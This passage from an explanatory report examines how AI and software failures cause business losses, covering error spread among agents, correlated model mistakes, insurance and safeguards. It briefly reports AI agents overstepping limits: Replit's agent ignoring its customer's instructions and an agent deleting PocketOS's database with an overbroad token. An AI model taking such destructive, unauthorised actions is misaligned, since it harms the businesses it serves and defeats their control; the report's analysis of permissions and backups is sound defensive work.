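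The mistake did the most harm when every agent communicated with every other. Removing connections at random until the agents formed a simple chain reduced the effect by up to 19%. That reduction is modest compared with the one Nagaraj and Lee calculated for a fleet divided into isolated groups. The two results measure different things, but a chain also gives less protection than isolated groups because it still links all the agents.

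Removing connections between agents may not help if the remaining ones all run through one agent, because any mistake that agent accepts goes to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through groups that were highly connected or relied on a hub, and more slowly when communication was decentralised.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to wrong input, then combines the responses to predict what the whole group will do. Its tests cover six arrangements of agents and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. In its model, the outcome depends on which agents communicate with each other, where the mistake enters, and which agent's output counts as the final answer. For instance, a mistake by the agent that writes the final report can affect the outcome without spreading to other agents.

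Adding a checking step can make a system less accurate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers. Suppose a group of models is right 90% of the time. A checker that corrects half of the wrong answers but spoils 6% of the right ones adds 5 percentage points and removes 5.4, so accuracy falls to 89.6%. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which another remedy, debate between agents, did not consistently beat simpler methods such as a vote.

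It may work better to hide earlier mistakes from the model. In the running-total experiment, asking models to verify their own answers only partly stopped past errors from causing new ones. Removing the earlier answers from the conversation did reduce the problem. Earlier answers are easy to remove when each step needs only the latest total, but much harder to remove when an agent has to remember why it made a decision.

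Planted mistakes may be harder to correct than natural ones, because an agent instructed to be wrong will probably stick to its answer, while one that slipped might back down when another agent objects. On the other hand, the 500 questions had known answers. Agents in a business may be working on something that none of them can check, and a natural mistake is likely to be plausible.

### Different models, same wrong answer

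A firm that doesn't trust one model can ask a second model from another company. This works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guesses |
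|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A firm that replaces two models with more accurate ones could therefore see fewer errors overall, but a larger share of errors that both models make.

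Comparing the models with random guessing makes their shared errors look more surprising than they are, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would choose them too. Some questions are also faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. But such cases were rare, and most of the shared errors seem to be real mistakes by the models.

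Other researchers have reached the same conclusion with different methods. In a 2025 study that Kim and colleagues describe as concurrent, Goel and colleagues used a measure that accounts for each model's confidence in each option, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, which helps separate consistent mistakes from random ones.

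A second model is less useful as a checker when it shares the first model's errors. Suppose each model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a firm accepts an answer only if both agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and pick the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, so the firm accepts a wrong answer on about 0.33% of all questions. If they instead pick the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, that figure rises to 0.6%.

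The models may also get the same questions wrong more often than chance would predict, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. If the second model gets half of the first one's missed questions wrong, 3% of all answers are wrong but accepted, compared with 0.33% for independent models. The second model then catches 70% of the first one's mistakes instead of 97%. That is still useful, but a firm that assumed independence would have nine times as many undetected errors as it expected.

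The problem also affects tests of new models. Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade other models' answers, as many developers do to save money. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Graders also underrated models better than themselves, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong.

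In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real CVs for 30 real jobs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of monoculture predicts this kind of result. The comparison with random ranking exaggerates the harm, though, because some of those applicants presumably didn't suit the job and good human recruiters at every firm would have rejected them too.

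### Simulated markets

Shared errors could be especially costly in financial markets, where one trader's decision changes the price that others see. The evidence so far is mixed. The Federal Reserve staff study by Hansen and Lee found that unmodified models herded less than finance professionals in a classic laboratory game. Traders in the game act one after another, and each receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. People often ignore their own hint and follow the crowd, but the models relied mostly on the hint.

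Hansen and Lee saw some models herd after being told to maximise profit. This may be reasonable, because several earlier trades may contain more information than one private hint. But it means a brokerage could make steady AI traders copy others by changing a sentence in their instructions. The game is also well known in economics, so models may have learned the textbook answer from published papers, and they might be less steady in a market that doesn't resemble the textbook version.

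*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found much more human behaviour when AI agents traded with one another in a simulated asset market. The agents sold winning investments too early, held on to losing ones, and expected recent price trends to continue. These habits measurably affected the market's stability. The agents also acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors usually do. A person who expects prices to fall may hesitate for a week before selling, and the agents lacked that slack.

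The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. Hansen and Lee's traders received a clear hint, while those in the later study had to forecast prices from past movements, which allows biases to have more effect. Changing the instructions also changed the traders' behaviour in the later study. A firm could therefore correct a bias by changing the instructions, but a badly worded instruction could have the same effect on every account that uses it.

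*Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of language models in simulated asset markets, concludes that the models can produce such varied outcomes that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. If a bank tested its trading agents in ten simulations and no bubble formed, it would therefore have weak grounds for expecting none in the eleventh.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents shop for customers by searching for businesses, asking questions and paying, while other agents reply for the businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers can calculate how well each customer could have done. With ideal search results, the leading models came close to the best possible outcome, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times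 as valuable as a better offer.

In such a market, a minor software fault that delayed a restaurant's replies by a few seconds could lose it most of its orders, even though its food and prices hadn't changed. A human customer comparing three menus would probably not notice the delay. Most of the lost customers would still eat somewhere else, so the restaurant's loss would be much larger than the economy's.

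## Incident counts, surveys and loss estimates

None of these experiments measures how often AI malfunctions hurt real businesses or what they cost in total. To estimate this, researchers and insurers count published incidents, survey executives, or calculate from a few known quantities. The results are rough. The day after one cloud outage, published estimates of its cost differed by a factor of more than 100.

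### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. People submit news reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an old one. The Kiro case is number 1442, which gives a rough idea of the collection's size. Stanford University's AI Index uses the database for its yearly count, which rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024.

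The OECD's monitor has far more entries because software finds them. The software scans news from around the world and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. The monitor's definition of an incident also includes harm that AI leads to indirectly, which Hoffmann's study would often have excluded. The gap between the two totals therefore reflects how each collection works and is little evidence about AI.

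Both totals include deepfakes, scams and other deliberate misuse, which anyone studying malfunctions would have to remove first. Each entry also counts once, whether it records one embarrassing answer or a failure that stopped a thousand firms.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many decisions AI systems make each year, so incident counts can't show whether the rate of incidents per use is rising or falling. Incidents in the Stanford count rose by 56% in a year. The rate would have fallen by 22% if companies doubled their use of AI over the same period, but risen by 25% if use grew by only a quarter.

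### Outage records

AI providers list their outages on public status pages. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* notes, for example, that Anthropic reported more errors than usual across its models on 16 November 2026, and trouble joining calls in a test version of Claude Meetings on 16 and 17 November. Anthropic attributed the trouble with calls to higher demand than expected.

These records do have a denominator, the total hours in a month, so a provider can state uptime as a percentage. A service with 99.5% uptime is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. That could be one long stoppage or 40 short ones, and customers whose work can wait a few minutes may not notice the short ones.

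Uptime also leaves out wrong answers. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made some of Claude's responses worse since early August. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The service kept answering throughout, so uptime alone would not have revealed the problem to customers.

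Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users, covers many companies at once. According to UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week*, which relays a Fortune article, American complaints in the week of the Microsoft and FAA failures were four times the usual number. Mark Giles of Ookla, the site's parent company, said that Downdetector records complaints, not confirmed faults, and doesn't determine causes. The count also depends on how many people use a service and how readily they complain. Problems at Chase produced about 90,000 American reports and Microsoft's outage nearly 3.9 million, but Microsoft's outage was not necessarily 43 times as costly, since someone who can't pay rent may be worse off than someone who can't read email.

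Giles also said that major outages, meaning more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, have generally become rarer since 2022. Patrick Anderson, head of the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, told CBS News in *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) that 2026 had brought more disruption from technical failures and cyberattacks than any time since the American blackout of 2003. Both could be right, since Anderson's firm mainly measures cost and a few very expensive outages can outweigh many smaller ones, but neither man was counting failures caused by AI.

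### More changes at the same failure rate

As with the banks' patches, making more code changes with AI's help leads to more failures unless each change becomes safer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, which he measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect.

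The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowing for trends that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5.

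Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, stayed at about the same share of all pull requests. That is mildly reassuring, but more changes can still mean more failures. If one change in 500 causes a serious failure, a team of 100 developers that went from 2,120 changes a month to 4,430 would go from about four serious failures a month to about nine. To stay at four, the team would have to make each change less than half as likely to cause one.

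The study shows a small example of this effect. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the model implies that each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth even though the number of reverts rose.

A revert is also only a proxy for harm, because a failure that nobody notices leaves no revert. Engineers may write a new fix instead of reverting, and they sometimes undo a harmless change because a customer disliked it. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after a change labelled as AI-written, but they opened more new features by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and warn that their measures miss incidents and defects that take longer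 to appear. For three months, these measures would have shown no problem with Microsoft's July fix.

Meanwhile, the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times in number, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Nobody has shown that automated reviews catch the same faults as human reviews, and Kim and colleagues' findings about shared errors are a reason to doubt it.

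This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line on both kinds as in early 2024.

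### Asking executives

Surveys can include losses that were never reported in the news. In October 2025 the consulting firm EY published a survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Ninety-nine per cent said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million and called that figure conservative.

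A result of 99% usually means that the question was very broad. The risks that EY's respondents reported most often were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), and only the last is clearly a malfunction. A legal bill for complying late with a new rule could count as a loss from AI even if the system had worked perfectly. The $4.4 million figure is at most 0.44% of annual revenue for companies of this size, which is small enough that an executive might be guessing.

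McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% said they had seen at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported one that came from inaccurate output. The inaccuracy figure is closer to a measure of malfunction than EY's headline figure, but it doesn't measure how much money anyone lost, so a wrong answer that a clerk spotted in a minute would count the same as one that spoiled a month of invoices.

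Neither survey measured what share of companies lose money from AI errors, so the results don't support the claim that between half and nearly all of them do. Both firms also sell advice on adopting and governing AI, which gives them a reason to ask questions that make the need for advice look large.

*The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (Oxford Economics, 2026), a survey of 2,000 executives conducted with Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, gives a larger figure of $600 billion. That is $300 million per company if it covers all of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. The introduction mentions AI agents as a new point of failure, but the survey questions were about downtime triggered by cybersecurity incidents, so the total can't be used as an estimate of the cost of AI accidents.

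A more useful survey would ask each firm what its AI system most recently got wrong, how long it took someone to notice, and which of the costs appear in its accounts. Fewer executives would be able to answer, but the share who could not would also be informative.

### Two estimates in the billions

The best-known loss estimates are for the CrowdStrike crash and Microsoft's November 2026 outage, both failures of ordinary software. They still show how people estimate such losses, and people will probably use the same methods when an AI service fails on that scale.

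Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike's IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024). The estimate covers direct losses of revenue and gross profit, but not lost productivity or damage to reputations. Healthcare companies accounted for $1.94 billion and banks for $1.15 billion.

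CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* has a misleading headline, because the estimated $5.4 billion loss averages $10.8 million across all 500 companies. The $44 million figure matches an average over about 123 companies, and TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* reports that Parametrix thought about a quarter of the 500 were affected. By this estimate, most of the Fortune 500 lost nothing. Parametrix also told Reuters that the worldwide cost could be $15 billion. That estimate required much more guesswork because most of the world's businesses are smaller and publish less information.

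Anderson said the CrowdStrike failure would cost far more than $1 billion. Nam (2024), in *Microsoft IT outage could cost over $1 billion*, relays Anderson's reasoning from CNN. An earlier hack of a company that supplies software to American car dealers had cost an estimated $1 billion, and the CrowdStrike failure affected many more people and businesses. This comparison gives a sensible minimum but is little help in estimating the actual cost.

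Anderson's firm estimated that the Microsoft outage caused a loss of about $7 billion. According to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*, Anderson assumed that most users suffered only inconvenience, but that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday had their work disrupted enough to cause an economic loss. That comes to as many as 77 million disrupted days of work, at about $91 each. Averaged over all Microsoft 365 users, of whom there are about 430 million according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the loss is roughly $16 per user.

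Pay gives a rough check on the $91. An analyst quoted by Fierce Network after the CrowdStrike failure estimated the cost of lost time by assuming that each idle employee earns $80,000 a year. (He converted that to $28 an hour, but over a normal working year of 2,080 hours it is about $38.) At $38 an hour, $91 is the pay for 2.4 hours. Losing that much time to a day without email seems plausible for somebody whose work depends on it, but far too much for somebody who used the phone instead.

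The total depends as much on the number of people as on the hours. If only half as many users had serious trouble on Friday, the total would fall by $2.3 billion. Anderson called the estimate a starting point and said his firm didn't know the full extent.

Catching up could make a bigger difference. If users made up half of the lost work the following week at no extra cost, the loss would fall to $3.5 billion, or about $8 per user. If they made up three-quarters, it would fall to $1.75 billion. Paying overtime to catch up would raise the loss again. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the owner of an Australian shower-screen maker put her loss for the day at 30,000 Australian dollars or more, because she couldn't receive orders or pass them to suppliers but still had to pay her staff. Some of those orders presumably arrived on Monday, but she couldn't recover the wages, and the backlog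 threatened to delay other deliveries.

Antena 3 adds that the total could rise if Microsoft had to refund subscriptions, which Anderson put at about $0.8 billion a day. A refund would not increase the loss to the economy as a whole, because it only moves part of that loss from the customer to Microsoft. Anderson makes the same point about insurance payments, which move losses to the insurer.

Productivity estimates put a price on idle hours, so they capture very little of some harms, such as a late cancer diagnosis. IBTimes Australia reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, general practices and community services, some of which cancelled operations or had trouble with urgent cancer referrals.

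The estimates of $7 billion for Microsoft's outage and $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike's do not establish which cost more, because they measure different losses. Parametrix counted lost revenue and profit at a few hundred very large American companies at most, while Anderson counted lost working time around the world. A firm whose staff sat idle while sales continued would be counted only in an estimate like Anderson's.

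Estimates made during an outage deserve even less trust. After Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, PC Gamer's *Estimates on the financial impact of yesterday's AWS outage* collected figures from $75 million an hour to "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The trouble lasted about 15 hours, so the lower figure implies a total loss of about $1.1 billion. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, or $120 billion for each of 250 working days. The higher estimate would mean that the outage cost more than a full day's output, although most shops, factories and hospitals stayed open.

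Insurers also use hypothetical scenarios. *Cloud Down*, published in 2018 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimates that if a leading cloud provider went offline in the United States for three to six days, losses would be $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Companies have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then. The length of the outage is the part most relevant to AI, because insurers' worst cases last for days and no major AI provider has yet had a general outage that showed how businesses would respond by the third day.

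### Why insurers expected to pay so little

Insured losses are easier to estimate than total losses because contracts define them. Even so, estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage varied widely. The table compares these estimates with Anderson's $7 billion figure and includes Parametrix's figures for CrowdStrike.

| Outage | Source of insured estimate | Insured loss | Share of estimated total |
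|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Parametrix | $540 million to $1.1 billion | 10–20% of $5.4 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | CyberCube | Under $100 million | Under 1.5% of $7 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300–500 million | 4–7% of $7 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Kovrr | Up to $700 million | Up to 10% of $7 billion |

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, also gave a cautious upper limit of $350 million, according to CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026). It reasoned that many firms had switched quickly to other ways of communicating, that no data was stolen or destroyed, and that most policies pay only if they cover accidental failures at an outside supplier. finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026) reports the view of the actuarial firm Meyerthole Siems Kohlruss that many contracts cover only malicious attacks, and adds that many companies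 have no cyber policy.

Waiting periods exclude more of the loss from cover. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026) cites the reinsurance broker Marsh Re as saying that cover typically starts after four hours for small companies and after 12 or more for large ones. The effect of a waiting period also depends on the time zone. Exchange Online was down from 4:20 pm on Thursday to 4:10 pm on Friday, London time. If a policy paid only for losses after the first 12 hours, a London office that opens at 9 am would have cover for about seven hours of Friday's work. A New York office with the same opening time would have cover for about two hours on Friday, because the outage there ran from 11:20 am to 11:10 am and the waiting period would include all of Thursday afternoon.

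The customer then has to prove the loss. Andrea DeField, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, said the central question was whether companies had lost income or only delayed it. A shop that sells through promotional emails might be able to show that it lost sales. A law firm that missed a deadline might face a claim from its own client, which is a different kind of loss and may fall under a different policy.

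*Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* (Ali, 2025) describes how Moody's, which models risks for insurers, estimated those losses. Moody's simulated many versions of the outage and calculated what about 1.84 million American cyber policies in a database would pay. The average result was $22 million, or about $12 per policy, with a 95% chance that the total would not exceed $76 million. Counting affected firms is a poor way to estimate losses. Property and construction ranked second among sectors by number of affected firms but was not in the top five by insured losses, while retail ranked fourth by affected firms and first by insured losses.

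### Many claims at once

Correlated losses make an insurer's total claims vary more from year to year, as the variance formula showed, and a single bad year can ruin the insurer. An insurer with 10,000 business customers and $500 million in reserve could survive a single claim of $400 million. If one faulty AI model cost every customer $120,000 in the same week, the claims would total $1.2 billion and the insurer would fail. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used an AI agent, but not for one provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses.

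Insurers call this accumulation risk. They manage it for hurricanes by selling policies in many places, because one storm can't hit both Florida and Japan. A shared model removes that protection because one failure can affect many countries at once. Microsoft's gateway failure affected users in more than 70 countries. Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* (2026) reports Deloitte India's warning that insurers have little claims history and inconsistent incident reports to use in pricing such events. So far, the concern is based more on calculations than on experience. The article notes that there was no established evidence of thousands of claims from the Microsoft outage.

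Some insurers have started to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's wording would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

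General liability policies mainly cover injury and damaged property, so for a purely financial loss the exclusions in professional liability policies matter more. A business whose AI system gives a customer ruinous advice could be uninsured if its cyber policy covers only attacks and its liability policy excludes AI. Such a broad exclusion also gives companies a new reason to dispute AI's part in an accident. Amazon had its own grounds for calling the Kiro deletion a user error, but a smaller company with such a policy might have to say the same to get its claim paid, and public records of what AI did would become less reliable.

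Other insurers, by contrast, now cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling such policies through Lloyd's. They pay if a system performs much worse than it did at the start, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Someone must therefore measure the system's accuracy before the policy begins, which many buyers of AI have never done.

### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

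Customers bear most of the cost of these failures. Cuthbertson's *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’* quotes Samuel Mather-Holgate, a financial adviser, who expected most businesses to recover little more than service credits, which reduce a future bill. Customers have to ask for these credits, according to Infobae.

Supplier contracts usually cap liability, often at the fees the customer has paid. Three days after the CrowdStrike crash, VCPost's *Is Crowdstrike Paying for the $1BN Damages Caused by the Global Outage?* (2024) reported that experts thought the company unlikely to pay for the damage. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to go ahead with a claim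 of gross negligence, to which liability caps often don't apply.

A liability cap weakens a supplier's incentive to prevent failures. Suppose a supplier could spend $2 million a year on better testing, which would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss to its customers from 2% to 1%. The testing would be worth buying because it would save an average of $5 million a year. But if contracts cap the supplier's liability at $20 million, the supplier itself would save an average of only $200,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to do the testing. The customers would be better off paying for it together, but each has little influence over the supplier alone and would benefit if the others paid.

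There is still a good case for liability caps. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion, less than the $5.4 billion loss that Parametrix attributed to the crash. Full liability could have bankrupted the company and left its customers without their security software. Customers also know whether they run an emergency room or a newsletter on the product, which the supplier can't see, and they can keep a manual fallback or buy insurance. They would have less reason to do either if the supplier covered every loss. Splitting the loss gives both sides some reason to be careful, though a split in which the supplier pays a few million dollars and the customer bears $500 million seems very lopsided.

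Damage to reputation partly makes up for the limits on what suppliers owe under contract. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the day of the crash, which cut its market value by roughly $9 billion, more than any contract would have cost it. The company soon promised more testing and staggered releases. But the shares recovered within months, and the penalty depended on everyone knowing whose file had crashed the machines. A supplier whose model mislabels 2% of brake parts without anyone noticing does not face a similar fall in its share price.

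Insurers could push firms to reduce the risk of AI malfunctions. In the nineteenth century, insurers of steam boilers sent inspectors, and an owner who neglected a boiler could lose his cover. An AI insurer could charge more to a firm that installs every model update immediately, or refuse to cover an agent with permission to delete backups. Deloitte India reports that cyber insurers already demand stronger security controls. An insurer also sees claims from many firms, so it may notice a shared fault that each firm took for bad luck.

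Insurance pricing encourages precautions only if premiums respond to the risk. Tom Dryden of the broker McGill and Partners told Business Insurance that he didn't expect the Microsoft outage to have a major effect on cyber premiums, and that cover for accidental failures at large technology suppliers had become common because insurers were competing for business. If a day-long worldwide failure barely changes premiums, a small company will hardly notice a discount for having a backup email system. Insurers also consider only the losses they cover, so they have no reason to charge a parts maker more because a stoppage there would idle uninsured garages. They have little influence over the AI supplier, which needs little liability insurance if its contracts cap what it owes.

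## Which safeguards limit the damage

Engineers know many ways to stop a small fault from causing large losses, but little public evidence shows how well each one works, partly because there is usually nothing to report when a safeguard succeeds. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared results with and without the safeguard, "seen to work" means it limited the damage in a real incident, and "recommended" means the case for it rests on reasoning or hindsight.

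| When it acts | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Strict checks on machine-made files | Recommended |
| Before release | Staged rollout | In daily use, but has missed serious defects |
| Before release | Load tests on the hardware in use | Recommended |
| At the moment of action | Narrow permissions, approval, delayed deletion, spending limits | Recommended |
| At the moment of action | Backups out of the agent's reach | Seen to work at Railway |
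| During spread | Isolated groups | Tested in part on AI agents; failed at Microsoft |
| During spread | Limits on retries | Recommended, with support from theory |
| During spread | Off switches and bypasses | Seen to work at Cloudflare |
| During spread | Queues | Seen to work for business email |
| After failure | Manual fallback | Seen to work in part at PocketOS |
| After failure | A second supplier | Natural experiments suggest a benefit |

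### Before release

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began with a file that the company trusted because its own software had written it. Afterwards, Cloudflare promised to check such files as strictly as files from users. Since Cloudflare completed repairs in May 2026, a program that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it either lets traffic through without the missing function ("failing open") or blocks it ("failing closed"). Bot detection now fails open because most shops would rather serve a few bots than turn everyone away, but a login check usually has to fail closed.

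These checks stop a file that is too long or badly formed. A file of the right length with wrong values would still pass, and the model would produce bad scores. To catch that, someone has to monitor the model's output, for instance with an alarm that goes off when the number of visitors labeled as bots suddenly doubles.

Staged rollout limits what a bad change can do before anyone notices. Cloudflare already released software this way, first to its employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else. But changes to settings skipped the stages and could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The November file skipped them too, as did a change on 5 December that cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

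Cloudflare now stages most of these changes too, and reverses them automatically if errors rise. It expects that the November file would now disrupt only a small percentage of traffic, which is believable because the file caused obvious errors within minutes. Staging also need not be slow. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of a single service, often before earlier ones had finished.

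Microsoft rolled out its July fix over several weeks and still missed the defect. A staged rollout catches a fault only if it appears while few machines have the change. This one appeared only under heavy load with an unusual mix of traffic, and Teams normally used the other gateway. Servers without the fix may also have hidden the problem by taking over work from the few that stalled, but by November every server had the fix.

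A slower rollout would probably not have helped much. If the three triggering conditions coincide on one day in 200, a four-week rollout has a 13% chance of including such a day, and an eight-week rollout has a 24% chance. A laboratory test can create the conditions deliberately, but Microsoft's load tests used the wrong traffic and mostly weaker machines. Microsoft's final post-incident report (2026) describes the three conditions as normal even in combination, so testing them together would have been reasonable. Microsoft now plans to include its newest servers, which have the most processor cores, in its load tests.

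The rollout system can also fail. Microsoft normally sends a change to a test group with no customer data, then to its own staff, and then to customers over several days. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that in a 2020 outage, a latent defect made the system send a change to every group at once.

### At the moment of action

Instructions are a weak safeguard because an AI agent can ignore them, as Replit's agent ignored its customer's. Permissions are stronger because the receiving system rejects any command they don't allow, whatever the agent has decided. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, an AI agent could not have used it to delete the database.

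Jer Crane, the company's founder, called for tokens limited to particular operations, confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and backups stored apart from the data. Railway, the hosting company, has since extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands sent by programs. Crane's customers noticed the loss the next morning, so the delay would have left time to cancel the deletion. It would be less useful for an archive that nobody opens for a month, because the deletion could become final before anyone noticed.

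After the Kiro deletion, Amazon said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This gives a second person a chance to catch an engineer's mistake before it affects customers. But the colleague who approves access may not see the commands an agent later runs with it.

Requiring approval for every command can make reviewers careless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 5,000 is dangerous. The reviewer sees a dangerous request about once every 25 working days and has probably stopped reading carefully by then. If only deletions and payments need approval, and they make up 2% of requests, the reviewer sees four a day. If these include all the dangerous requests, one in 100 should be refused. A person can realistically review these requests, though doing so still requires attention.

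Spending limits cap losses even when nobody is monitoring the system. An agent that can grant at most $5,000 in refunds a day can lose at most $35,000 between weekly reviews. A similar cap on production runs might have prevented most of the drinks maker's surplus cans. But a real surge in demand also hits the limit, so somebody has to be available to raise it.

Separate backups have the best record of these measures. Railway's copies at another site, beyond the reach of the agent's token, saved PocketOS's data.

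Agents also need a limit on how many times they try to fix their own mistakes. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it again. Two attempts before calling a person would be a sensible default for an agent that restarts servers, though no public trial shows the best number.

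### When failover spreads the failure

Failover helps when the fault doesn't also affect the backup. On 8 April 2026, a network provider's change disrupted routes to Microsoft 365, and Microsoft rerouted traffic, according to Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026). The incident lasted only 27 minutes, based on the times in Microsoft's *MO1274150* (2026). In July, rerouting brought some relief while engineers reversed another networking change, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026).

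In November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Microsoft's systems to move all of Teams' worldwide traffic to the gateway that served email, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais*. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) reports that this helped trigger the defect, and that redirecting users from stalled servers then spread its effects worldwide.

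A safer failover system would first check the backup's spare capacity, then move only as much work as fits and reject the rest. In the earlier example, two AI providers each ran at 60% of capacity and one failed. The other provider had 40% to spare, so it could take two-thirds of the failed provider's work without harming its own customers.

Microsoft has announced three changes along these lines. By the end of 2026, it will move Teams traffic only in the affected region. It will also shrink its failure zones. In the first quarter of 2027, it will reserve a separate group of gateway servers for each service, so that trouble with Teams can't block email. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that some of the planned repairs have no date yet.

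Separate groups of servers cost more because they can't share spare capacity. Suppose email needs 60 servers in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, while meetings need 40 and then 60. A shared pool needs 100 servers, but two separate groups need 120. Isolation can also fail during a fault, as Microsoft's existing barriers between regions did.

### Slowing, switching off and waiting

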